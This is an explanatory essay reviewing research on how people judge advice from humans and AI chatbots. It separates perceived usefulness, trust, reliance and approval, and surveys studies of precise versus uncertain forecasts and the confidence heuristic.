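# When People Find AI Advice Useful but Do Not Trust It, or Trust It but Do Not Find It Useful

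## What do "useful" and "trusted" mean when someone takes advice?

People who receive advice judge whether it helps them, whether they can depend on the adviser, and whether they like the exchange. They then follow all, part, or none of the recommendation. Researchers have studied these responses in people who took advice from other people, from autopilots and other automated aids, and more recently from chatbots. The responses mostly agree, but a change in how an adviser talks can make the advice seem more useful and the adviser less dependable, or the reverse. In those cases, it matters a good deal which response the researchers recorded.

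Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, interviewed four students at the University of Edinburgh, including two who found ChatGPT useful but did not fully trust it. Tom (a pseudonym), a computer science undergraduate, had checked its answers and found them "accurate or close enough". He trusted it more than he had at first, but said, "I still wouldn't trust it fully for important tasks." Ishaan, a postgraduate, was content to have it correct his grammar, but he stopped trusting it for anything complicated after he looked up references it had given him and found that they did not exist.

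The survey that went with the interviews, of 115 students, gives a different picture on average. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5, against 2.85 among those who used it less. So regular use and trust tend to come together, while a particular person can have plenty of one and little of the other. (How often people use a thing is only a rough guide to how useful they find it.)

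### Two definitions

Perceived usefulness usually means the degree to which a person believes that using a system would improve their performance. This definition comes from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989 to explain why people adopt some software and not other software. MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness* reprints the six questionnaire items Davis used to measure it. They cover whether the product would help people finish tasks faster, do their job better, get more done, be more effective and work more easily, and whether they would find it useful. None of them covers what happens if the product is wrong. Applied to advice, perceived usefulness is a person's belief that the advice helps them do what they want to do.

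In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, James Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. On this view, trust requires having something to lose, and being able to predict someone is not enough. They give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". People can predict how the boss will react to bad news, and that makes them hesitate to bring any.

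Lee and See's *Trust in automation* applies the idea to machines and changes it slightly. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See preferred "attitude" to "willingness" because they drew on the psychology of Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behavior, with other factors also affecting the outcome. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, so defining trust as switching it on would make this operator seem to have none.

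Usefulness and trust overlap, since both concern help toward a person's goals, but trust also involves exposure to risk. A programmer who can immediately test a suggested line of code needs hardly any trust to find it useful. This casts some doubt on what trust questions measure in practice. Bouyzourn and Birch's students reported the most trust in ChatGPT for coding and summarising, and they could at least test the code. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, a high trust score for coding may reflect low risk more than willingness to bear risk. People can also trust an adviser without getting useful advice. A friend who admits to knowing nothing about pensions may be someone a person would trust with their savings, but the admission does not help that person choose a pension.

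Trust can also be misplaced. Lee and See use *calibration* to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In their example of distrust, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Calibration* also describes how well an adviser's confidence matches their accuracy. A forecaster who claims to be 90 percent sure is well calibrated if such claims turn out right about nine times in ten.

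### What people do with the advice

Reliance is the behavior of following advice or moving an estimate toward it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. They distinguish reliance from trust, partly because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues note that an employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm done.

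The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers match the advice. The trouble, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out, is that someone who already held the adviser's opinion then counts as relying on it. Some experimenters therefore ask for an answer before the advice as well as after, and count how often people drop their first answer for the adviser's. Where the answers are numbers they can do better, with a quantity called the weight of advice:

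weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, hears an adviser say 160, and settles on 130. The two guesses were 60 coins apart and the person moved 30 toward the adviser's, so the weight is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. Staying at 100 would give 0, and adopting 160 would give 1. If the adviser had also said 100, the formula would divide by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia to other people, dropped 2.33 percent of answers for that reason.

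*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 percent when the description was neutral, and 48 percent when it suggested good advice. Even in the last case, people gave the advice slightly less weight than if they had simply averaged it with their own estimate, which usually improves accuracy when the two estimates are independent and well-meant.

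Experimenters have often read this weight as a sign of trust, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the same mean weight can result from different behavior. If ten people have a mean weight of 0.3, each may have moved about a third of the way, or seven may have ignored the adviser and three copied the answer. Soll and Larrick raised this concern, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Second, the weight depends on the person as well as the adviser. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people's confidence in their own first estimate and their trust in the advice together predicted how far they discounted it. Someone who thinks well of the adviser could therefore still give the advice a low weight because they are very sure of their own estimate.

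The weight also doesn't show whether the advice helped. Going from 100 to 130 gives a weight of 0.5 however many coins the jar holds, but it cuts the person's error from 40 to 10 if the jar holds 140 and raises it from 10 to 40 if the jar holds 90. The outcome is how well people do after the advice, in accuracy or money, and an experimenter has to know the right answer or the payoff to measure it. Raees and Papangelis's term "appropriate reliance" covers both behavior and correctness, because it means taking correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Someone who accepts everything from an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time will also be right 80 percent of the time, without distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

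Approval is an overall favorable reaction, such as a satisfaction score, a thumbs-up or the choice of one reply over another. It is easy to collect but does not show why someone liked a reply, which may be because it helped, sounded honest or was pleasant to read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI to produce replies that score highly with a second model, which is trained on records of which replies people preferred. If a style of reply raises perceived usefulness and lowers trust, preferences alone do not show which of the two the training will strengthen.

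### From terms to questions

Recent experiments use questions to measure whether people find advice useful and trust it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants read a story about someone's financial situation and rated one piece of advice on ten items. They also ranked three replies to a new story. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants judged an AI's response to a conflict with another person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants answered questions about an adviser after talking with it.

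| Measure | What participants answered or did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | Whether using the product would "improve my job performance" | MeasuringU, from Davis |
| Trust | Agreement that "The advisor was honest" | *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* |
| Trust | Whether they would trust the advice in the situation of the person in the story | *Trustworthy FinAInce* |
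| Intended reliance | Whether they would feel comfortable following it | *Trustworthy FinAInce* |
| Approval | A rating of the response's quality | *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* |
| Approval | A ranking of three replies from most to least preferred | *Trustworthy FinAInce* |

People who say they intend to rely on advice are predicting their own behavior, so their answers don't measure actual reliance. Trust items aren't interchangeable either, since some concern character, such as honesty, and others concern competence. The scale in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* scores moral trust and performance trust separately, and asking about an adviser's performance is close to asking about usefulness. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found that researchers define and measure trust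 inconsistently. Some of the correlation between trust and usefulness may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

### How closely the two ratings go together

Trust and perceived usefulness go together fairly closely, but not closely enough for one to stand in for the other. Anton, Oesterreich and colleagues, in *Painting A Holistic Picture of Trust in and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, searched the literature in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They found a correlation of .61 across the ten studies that reported both measures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, drew on 65 articles about AI assistants from 2015 to 2024 and found a correlation of .42. A single survey of patients, *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, found .55.

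Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that goes with variation in the other, which here is between 18 and 37 percent. How useful people find an assistant therefore leaves most of the variation in their trust unexplained, although some of that unexplained variation will be measurement noise.

Results also vary widely among studies. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of .69 in Eastern countries and only .23 in Western ones. *Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis of forty publications on chatbots, found that the effect of usefulness on trust was stronger in Western cultures. Because these two syntheses conflict, it seems best to draw no conclusion about culture. Some of the variation may come from Zhang and colleagues' method. When a study did not report a correlation, they converted a regression coefficient into one, and such coefficients depend on the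 other variables in the regression.

Researchers have modeled the link between trust and perceived usefulness in both directions. In Anton and colleagues' model, trust raises perceived usefulness, with a path coefficient of .44, but has no significant direct effect on the intention to use the assistant. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026), pooled 40 studies and modeled usefulness as raising trust, with a path coefficient of .75. As a model coefficient, that figure is not comparable with the raw correlations above. Both groups worked from tables of correlations, which alone cannot establish whether trust affects perceived usefulness or the reverse.

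Ratings of trust and usefulness may be correlated even though neither affects the other. Someone who likes AI in general, or who simply enjoyed the exchange, may rate every item a point higher. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Suppose each rating is the sum of a general impression, which the two ratings share, and a specific judgment, which they do not. If the general impression and the two specific judgments vary equally and independently, the general impression supplies half the variance of each rating, and the ratings correlate at exactly .5. That is in the middle of the published figures, even though the specific judgments of usefulness and trust are unrelated. This does not prove that halo effects produce the real correlations, but it does mean that a correlation of .5 is weak evidence that trust and usefulness depend on each other.

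Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) found in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* that ratings moved together in a similar way. They asked 280 Italians to imagine six AI systems that either generated content or made recommendations, in medicine, insurance or personal relationships. People rated how much they trusted each system, how willing they were to comply with it, how likely they were to recommend it and how willing they were to disclose that they used it. The abstract lists perceived utility among the ratings, but none of the four questions measured it. The closest is perhaps the question about recommending the system, so the experiment cannot show how far trust and usefulness themselves moved together.

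Trust, compliance, willingness to recommend the system to others and willingness to disclose information were all rated lowest for personal relationships and highest for insurance, and all were higher overall for systems that made recommendations than for generative systems. People with a more favorable attitude to AI in general gave higher ratings on all four, by similar amounts (the coefficients were .50 for trust, .47 for compliance, .49 for recommending to others and .41 for disclosure). The four ratings did not always differ together, however. Among generative systems, the one for insurance scored higher than the one for medicine on trust, compliance and recommending to others, but the difference in willingness to disclose was not significant. Within insurance, people trusted the generative system less than the one that made recommendations and were less willing to recommend it to others,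 but the difference in compliance was not significant.

### What would count as a divergence

A divergence is a case in which one change in communication moves two measures in opposite directions, or moves one and leaves the other unchanged. The exceptions in the experiment by Guidi and colleagues resemble divergences but do not meet this definition, because the kind of system or its field of use changed, not the way it communicated. Also, finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect is not evidence that the two effects differ, because the second may be only slightly smaller or noisier than the first.

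To show that usefulness and trust diverge, a study has to measure them separately, with questions that do not overlap. It also has to randomize which of two wordings of the same advice people see, so that any difference in the ratings comes from the wording rather than from the readers or the quality of the advice. It then has to compare the wording's effect on usefulness ratings with its effect on trust ratings. A claim that one rating did not change requires an estimate precise enough to rule out a meaningful change. Claims about reliance or outcomes require separate measurements.

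Neither a low nor a high correlation between usefulness and trust is enough to tell whether the two diverge. Suppose three people read a gentle version of some advice and three others read a blunt version, and each person rates it from 1 to 7.

| Version | Usefulness ratings | Trust ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Blunt | 4, 5, 6 | 2, 3, 4 |

Within each group the correlation is a perfect 1, because whoever finds the advice more useful also trusts it more. Yet bluntness raised average usefulness from 4 to 5 and lowered average trust from 4 to 3. Across all six people the correlation is .45, close to Zhang and colleagues' pooled figure. Two ratings could also be unrelated across people while a new wording raised both by a point, and the wording would then have caused no divergence.

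Pooling participants across experimental conditions can reverse the sign of a correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, the correlation between people's trust in the system and how often they agreed with its advice was .425 over all participants. Within the three explanation conditions it was −.35, −.17 and −.35, though the −.17 could not be distinguished from zero. For both results to hold, average trust and average agreement must both have been higher in some conditions than in others. Someone who saw only the pooled figure would conclude that more trusting participants followed the AI more often, but this was not true within any of the three conditions.

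## Do people prefer human advisers who are precise and sure?

An adviser who does not know the exact answer can give a range, but a narrower range is more informative and less likely to be right. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, give the example of two people who both arrive at a meeting at 5:15. John had promised to come at 5:00 and Bill at "fivish". John's lateness seems to matter more because his promise was more precise, but that promise also gave the others more to plan around.

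Ilan Yaniv, a psychologist, and Dean Foster, a statistician, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. It is a little like a trade-off between trust and usefulness, since a precise estimate is easier to act on but a cautious one is safer to rely on. But precision can also make an adviser look knowledgeable, which may raise trust. People could therefore prefer precise advisers because they find them useful, because they trust them, or both.

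### Accuracy and informativeness

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to rank estimates by preference. In one study, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. They learned that the correct answer was 159. Ninety percent said that 140 to 150 was better, although only 50 to 300 contained the answer.

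Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, explain this result by the norms of conversation. Listeners expect a speaker to be informative as well as truthful. A forecast that inflation next year will be between 2 and 20 percent will very probably be correct, but it hardly helps anyone choose a mortgage.

Yaniv and Foster also proposed a rule for predicting which estimate people will prefer. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, restate it as follows:

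score = |t − m| ÷ g + α × ln(g)

Here t is the true answer, m is the midpoint of the range, g is its width, and a lower score is better. The error divided by the width, which Yaniv and Foster call the normalized error, measures a miss relative to the precision the adviser claimed. The logarithm of the width penalizes vagueness. This penalty grows more slowly as ranges get wider, so going from a width of 10 to 20 adds as much to the score as going from 100 to 200. The weight α sets how much vagueness matters compared with error. With a weight of 1, the two estimates of United Nations membership score as follows.

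| | 140 to 150 | 50 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 145 | 175 |
| Distance from 159 | 14 | 16 |
| Width | 10 | 250 |
| Distance ÷ width | 1.40 | 0.06 |
| Logarithm of width | 2.30 | 5.52 |
| Score | 3.70 | 5.59 |

The narrow estimate scores better, and most respondents chose it. Yaniv and Foster fitted a weight of 0.74, which gives scores of 3.10 and 4.15. The wide estimate would score better only if the weight were below about 0.42.

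The rule also penalizes too much precision. Yaniv and Foster compare 120 to 140 with 130 to 132 as estimates of a number whose true value is 159. Both miss by a similar distance, but the normalized error is about 1.5 for the wider range and 14 for the narrower one. With a weight of 1, their total scores are about 4.4 and 14.7. The rule therefore implies that people like a range about as wide as its error, not that they always like narrow ranges.

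For a given error, the score is lowest, and therefore best, when the width equals the error divided by α. With the fitted weight of 0.74, the best width is about 1.35 times the error. But a range must be at least twice as wide as the error to reach the true answer, because only half of the width lies on each side of the midpoint. The best-scoring range therefore leaves out the true answer. If an adviser's best guess is 145 and the answer is 159, the best range by this rule runs from about 135.5 to 154.5. Advisers can't use this result to choose a range, because they don't know the error in advance, but it shows how little a range gains under this rule by containing the answer.

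Yaniv and Foster's rule probably gives too little weight to whether a forecast contains the right answer. Isengildina and Mattos tested the rule with 39 students, who imagined owning shares and said what they would pay for various forecasts of the share price. In the simplest questions, a student chose between a forecast of $48 to $52, which cost $30, and a narrower one whose price varied. The price at which the student switched showed how much the narrower forecast was worth to them. In one of their models, students would pay $4.10 more for a forecast that contained the final price and $2.46 less for each extra dollar of width, so containing the final price was worth about as much as making the range $1.70 narrower. Yaniv and Foster's rule adds no value for containing the final price, and it accounted for only 21 percent of the variation in what students would pay.

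These results are compatible with those from the United Nations question. Even if people give a fixed bonus to a range that contains the answer, enough extra width will cancel it, and 50 to 300 is 25 times as wide as 140 to 150. The amount the students would pay is also a closer measure of usefulness than a preference alone, since it depends on what the forecast is worth to a shareholder. But the money was imaginary, and someone might also pay more for a forecast because they trust it.

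In *Provider-user differences in perceived usefulness of forecasting formats*, Önkal and Bolger (2004) asked people directly how useful they found different forecast formats. People rated single numbers, the most precise format, as the least useful. They rated ranges with a 95 percent chance of containing the outcome as the most useful, followed by predictions of direction and then ranges with a 50 percent chance. The order was the same whether people took the role of providing forecasts or using them.

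The single number is the most precise of these formats, so this ranking seems to contradict the preference for informative estimates. A possible explanation is that a 95 percent range, unlike a single number, shows how far off the forecast might be. The estimate of 50 to 300 was wide and had no probability attached, so respondents could not tell whether the adviser was being careful or had no idea. People may value a statement of uncertainty but still dislike a range that rules out almost nothing.

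### Why advisers give ranges that are too narrow

If listeners reward informative answers, advisers have a reason to give them even when they know little. In their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95 percent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions, but only 43 percent of the ranges did. Another 44 people answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing how precise to be. Their ranges contained the answer 55 percent of the time and were not significantly different in width from the first group's.

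To be right 95 percent of the time, the median person in the 95 percent group would have had to make their ranges 17 times as wide. Even the person who needed the least widening would have had to make theirs 5 times as wide. Widening by 5 would turn a natural estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population into 80 to 380 million. Widening by 17 would make the range start below zero. Students who saw such ranges in class often called them worthless.

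Yaniv and Foster conclude that people use the width of a range to signal roughly how large an error to expect. Wider ranges went with larger errors, with average correlations between .71 and .82. A listener could therefore learn a good deal from the width of a range, but would be badly mistaken to believe the "95 percent" attached to it. In the previous section's terms, these advisers were informative but poorly calibrated.

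A reader's comment on the essay *the case for overconfidence is overstated* reasonably objects to this defense of narrow ranges. In conversation, a range that is right about half the time may well be appropriate, since a host doesn't want to hear that a dinner guest will come between 5 and 8. But a researcher who asks for a 90 percent range is asking for a wider one, and people should be able to give it. Habits of conversation could explain why they don't, but so could ordinary overconfidence, and we can't tell which from the hit rates alone.

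Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) support the idea that the wish to be informative plays some part in how precisely people answer. Their respondents could make their answers as coarse as they liked, but often gave answers that were too precise to meet their own standard of confidence, particularly when they knew little. When they could say "don't know", some did so to avoid choosing between an answer they doubted and one that was too vague, although "don't know" is even less informative to the person asking.

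### Judging a range before and after the outcome

The timing of rewards also encourages precision. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can tell at once whether a forecast is informative, but have to wait to find out whether it was accurate. An adviser who gives a narrow range may get credit immediately and lose it only if someone later checks the forecast and finds it wrong.

Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, asked people to judge the same forecasts before and after learning the outcome. In the first experiment, 250 Americans read about two geologists who predicted how far lava would flow from a volcano. Geologist A predicted 25 to 35 km and Geologist B predicted 5 to 55 km. Before learning the outcome, 88 percent thought A conveyed more certainty, and 87 percent thought A used the more advanced prediction models. Participants then learned that the lava had reached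 45, 55 or 65 km, and rated how correct each geologist had been from 1 to 7. At 45 km, A's average rating was 3.24 and B's was 5.31. At 55 km, the upper limit of B's range, A's average was 2.37 and B's was 5.47. B's average dropped to 4.11 only at 65 km, beyond that limit.

So the narrow range made a better impression at the start and a worse one at the end. Both geologists' ranges had the same midpoint, 30 km, and stating it made no difference. People seem to have judged a range right or wrong by whether the outcome fell inside it, with little regard for how far the outcome was from the midpoint.

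At first sight this conflicts with the United Nations question, where people also knew the answer and preferred the range that missed it. The difference may lie in what the researchers asked. Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better, which leaves room for informativeness, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each forecast was, which largely leaves it out. When the lava reached 45 km, Yaniv and Foster's rule with a weight of 1 gives A a score of 3.80 and B a score of 4.21, so A's forecast would be the better one overall even though people rated it far less correct. (With the fitted weight of 0.74 the two are almost exactly tied.)

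In their second experiment, Teigen and colleagues attached probabilities to the ranges. One geologist gave a 50 percent chance that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90 percent chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. A single geologist could have made both forecasts without contradiction. This time 87 percent of participants thought the geologist with the wide range conveyed more certainty, and 58 percent thought that geologist used the better models. Stating the probabilities thus reversed the impression that the expert with the narrower range is surer. People still called the narrow forecast wrong when the water went beyond it, although a 50 percent range should miss half the time.

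A later experiment in the same paper also measured trust. Norwegian students read that one hydrologist expected a lake to rise by 40 cm and another expected a rise of 20 to 60 cm. After learning the actual rise, they rated how accurate each forecast was, how expert each hydrologist seemed, and how much they would trust each one's future forecasts. The answers on expertise and trust were so strongly correlated (.80 for one hydrologist and .72 for the other) that the researchers averaged them.

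| Actual rise | Correctness, 40 cm forecast | Correctness, 20 to 60 cm forecast | Expertise and trust, 40 cm forecast | Expertise and trust, 20 to 60 cm forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 6.49 | 5.66 | 6.18 | 5.18 |
| 50 cm | 4.32 | 5.46 | 5.06 | 4.90 |
| 60 cm | 3.57 | 5.17 | 4.47 | 5.10 |
| 70 cm | 2.93 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 4.25 |

Precision helped the hydrologist's ratings when the forecast was exactly right and hurt them when it was off by 20 cm or more. In the 50 cm row, people rated the range more than a point more correct than the single number, but they rated both hydrologists about the same on expertise and trust. They may have given the more precise hydrologist some credit for a near miss. Averaged over all four outcomes, neither hydrologist had an advantage in expertise and trust.

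Students in this experiment rated trust only after the outcome, so it does not compare trust before and after. Önkal and Bolger had participants make forecasts in each format and rate the formats' usefulness both before and after feedback on performance. Participants rated every format as less useful after the feedback. The ratings people give as soon as they receive advice can therefore differ from those they would give later.

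### The confidence heuristic

Advisers can also seem sure by giving high probabilities. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

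Price and Stone explain this by a *confidence heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. For example, a moderate adviser might give each of ten stocks a 70 percent chance of rising, while an extreme adviser gives each a 90 percent chance. If seven rise, both advisers are right about the direction of seven stocks and wrong about three. But the moderate adviser's probabilities are more accurate. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome (counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0) is 0.21 for the moderate adviser and 0.25 for the extreme one. In Price and Stone's third experiment, students credited the extreme adviser with more correct calls because that adviser sounded more confident.

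This shortcut is reasonable when people know nothing else about an adviser, because those who know more are often more confident. But it can mislead people when advisers raise their confidence without knowing more. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, therefore varied confidence and accuracy independently. They asked 184 people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with help from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95 percent confident and others about 30 percent. For the first five photographs, some advisers were always right and others always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

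Confidence helped accurate advisers, but people gave low credibility ratings to advisers who were confident and wrong. In a second study, participants either could not find out how accurate the adviser had been or had to pay to find out. In both cases, confident advisers had more influence, whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying information about a more confident adviser's record, even though it would have shown them if the confidence was unjustified.

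Sah and colleagues measured influence separately from credibility, using the weight of advice, because they thought people might dislike a confident adviser and still follow their advice. But the credibility score averaged six statements, including "I trusted my advisor", "I liked my advisor" and "I took my advisor's advice", so it combined trust, approval and people's own reports of reliance. A low score shows that the adviser made a bad impression, but not which of these suffered most.

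### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

In Price and Stone's experiments, the more confident adviser also gave more certain forecasts. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated how sure the adviser sounded from how uncertain the advice was. Its 11 studies had 4,806 participants, who forecast uncertain events after receiving advice and then either rated the advice's quality or chose between two advisers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the wordings from studies in which people predicted the results of that day's games. An unsure adviser would say "I am not sure, but I think that the Chicago Cubs will win". A confident adviser giving certain advice would say that the Cubs will win. A confident adviser giving uncertain advice would put the Cubs' chance of winning at 57 percent, or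 say that they were "more likely" to win. For basketball, the uncertain advice might be that two teams would score between 197 and 217 points.

Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed. They gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, as the confidence heuristic would predict. But they rated advice with probabilities or ranges at least as highly as certain advice. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

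The reason may be that these expressions give a listener different information. An adviser who says "I am not sure" describes their own state of mind and leaves the listener to guess the Cubs' chances. An adviser who puts the chance at 57 percent tells the listener how close the game is likely to be, and can be entirely confident in that figure. Anyone who follows baseball also knows that an adviser who flatly predicts a win can't know the result. If the Cubs' chance is 57 percent, a prediction that they will win will be wrong 43 percent of the time.

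The exception was that participants gave lower ratings to an otherwise confident adviser who said that a team would "probably" win, although they did not mind "more likely". The two expressions mean nearly the same thing, so the amount of uncertainty cannot explain the difference. One guess is that "probably" sounds like a hedge on the speaker's own prediction, while "more likely" sounds like a comparison of the teams. Whatever the reason, the exception shows that small changes of wording can matter, and they may also matter when an AI adviser expresses doubt.

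Price and Stone's results do not fit neatly into this distinction. Both of their advisers gave probabilities, so both expressed uncertainty, yet students still preferred the one with the more extreme numbers. This may be because, when two advisers both give probabilities, such as 90 and 70 percent, the larger number looks like the stronger claim. But if one adviser only says "will win" and another says 57 percent, the number adds information that the flat prediction lacks. Gaertig and Simmons's studies show that people tolerate numerical uncertainty, but not that they can tell a well-calibrated number from an exaggerated one.

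Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, later tested whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants predicted sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other survey respondents' answers. They could earn money for accuracy. They made their own prediction and then saw the best guess of an adviser or a statistical model. For a football game, the model might predict 45 total points. Half of the participants in such a study saw only that number, and the others also saw that there was a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60.

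In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's. In the sports studies, they were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's when it came with a range. In one study that measured the weight of advice instead, the range raised it by 0.03 to 0.04. These effects are small, and the effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten sports studies. But the range increased the use of advice in 11 of the 12 studies, so it is unlikely that a reasonable range discourages people from using advice.

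Gaertig and Simmons suggest two ways a range could have this effect. It might make the adviser more credible, since someone who claims to know exactly what will happen is hard to believe. It might also let people check their own estimates. A participant who had guessed 65 points would see that this was outside the model's range of 30 to 60 and might switch for that reason. The first explanation is about trust and the second is about usefulness. The main measure was whether people followed the advice, so it cannot show which is right.

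Following the advice more often did not always help participants either. The advice beat people's own predictions in every study where Gaertig and Simmons designed it to be good. In the studies and conditions with random advice, people would have done better to keep their own predictions. The effect of adding a range did not depend on the quality of the advice, so an interval that looks careful could increase reliance on a bad forecaster as well as on a good one.

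### When less confidence looks like more expertise

Some people read high confidence as a bad sign. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants who did poorly tended to see highly confident forecasters as more expert, while those who did well tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence and moderately confident advisers as more expert. This difference disappeared when the situation itself suggested that the outcome was fairly certain.

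Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser who says 55, 60, 90 and 95 percent could therefore look more expert than one who says 85 percent every time, despite having a lower average confidence, because the variation suggests an ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. As with the confidence heuristic, this impression can be wrong, since an adviser could vary the numbers at random.

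Whether people prefer a precise adviser also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Rude, Fox and Hershfield, 2023) distinguishes questions that someone could answer with enough knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from questions that depend on chance (aleatory uncertainty). In the first study, 299 people compared an adviser who said an investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years with one who said $5,000 to $7,000. The more people thought the return depended on chance, and the less they thought it was knowable, the more they favored the range. The same held for contractors' bids and climate projections, with correlations between .35 and .43.

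Correlations like these might only show that certain people like both ranges and talk of chance, so Rude and colleagues also changed how the uncertainty looked. In one experiment, 700 people imagined hiring a stock trader and compared five candidates. One candidate predicted a share price of $575, and the others gave ranges, the narrowest from $565 to $585 and the widest from $495 to $655. Some participants saw a chart of the stock's past performance in absolute terms, which makes prices look more knowable, and others saw it in relative terms, which makes prices look more random. Those who saw the relative changes preferred wider ranges, both when rating the candidates and when choosing whom to hire.

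In another study by Rude and colleagues, participants judged people who either recalled the total score of a basketball game they had watched or predicted the total for a game that evening. For the finished game, participants thought less of people who gave wider ranges. For the future game, they preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide. This makes sense because a wide range for a finished game suggests a poor memory, while a single number for a future game suggests that the speaker has overlooked luck.

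This may be why Gaertig and Simmons found so little dislike of uncertain advice, since most of their studies concerned games that nobody had played yet. Their findings may not extend to advisers who give a range for a fact that can be looked up, such as the length of a river. Future stock prices are a less clear case, since people seem to differ over whether a good analyst can know them. Presenting them as knowable would favor Price and Stone's overconfident adviser.

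### Usefulness, trust or overall preference

Only one of these studies asked people directly how useful they found a way of giving advice, and most of the trust questions were mixed with questions about competence or liking.

| Study | What people judged or did | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Önkal and Bolger | How useful each forecast format was | Perceived usefulness |
| Isengildina and Mattos | What they would pay for a forecast | Overall value, closest to usefulness |
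| Yaniv and Foster, 1990 | Which of two aides was more credible and whom they would consult again | Overall preference, mixed with trust |
| Yaniv and Foster, 1995 | Which estimates they preferred | Overall preference |
| Price and Stone | Which adviser they preferred and how much each one knew | Overall preference and perceived knowledge |
| Palmeira and Heath | How expert a forecaster was and which one they would choose | Perceived expertise and overall preference |
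| Teigen and colleagues | How expert a forecaster was and whether they would trust future forecasts | Trust, averaged with expertise |
| Sah and colleagues | Six statements about the adviser, and changes to their own estimates | Trust mixed with liking and other judgments, and reliance |
| Gaertig and Simmons, 2018 | How persuasive, competent and trustworthy the adviser was, among other qualities, or which adviser they would choose | Trust mixed with competence, and overall preference |
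| Rude and colleagues | How credible, competent and trustworthy a forecaster was, among other qualities, and whom they would hire | Trust mixed with competence, and overall preference |
| Gaertig and Simmons, 2023 | Whether they used the adviser's prediction | Reliance |

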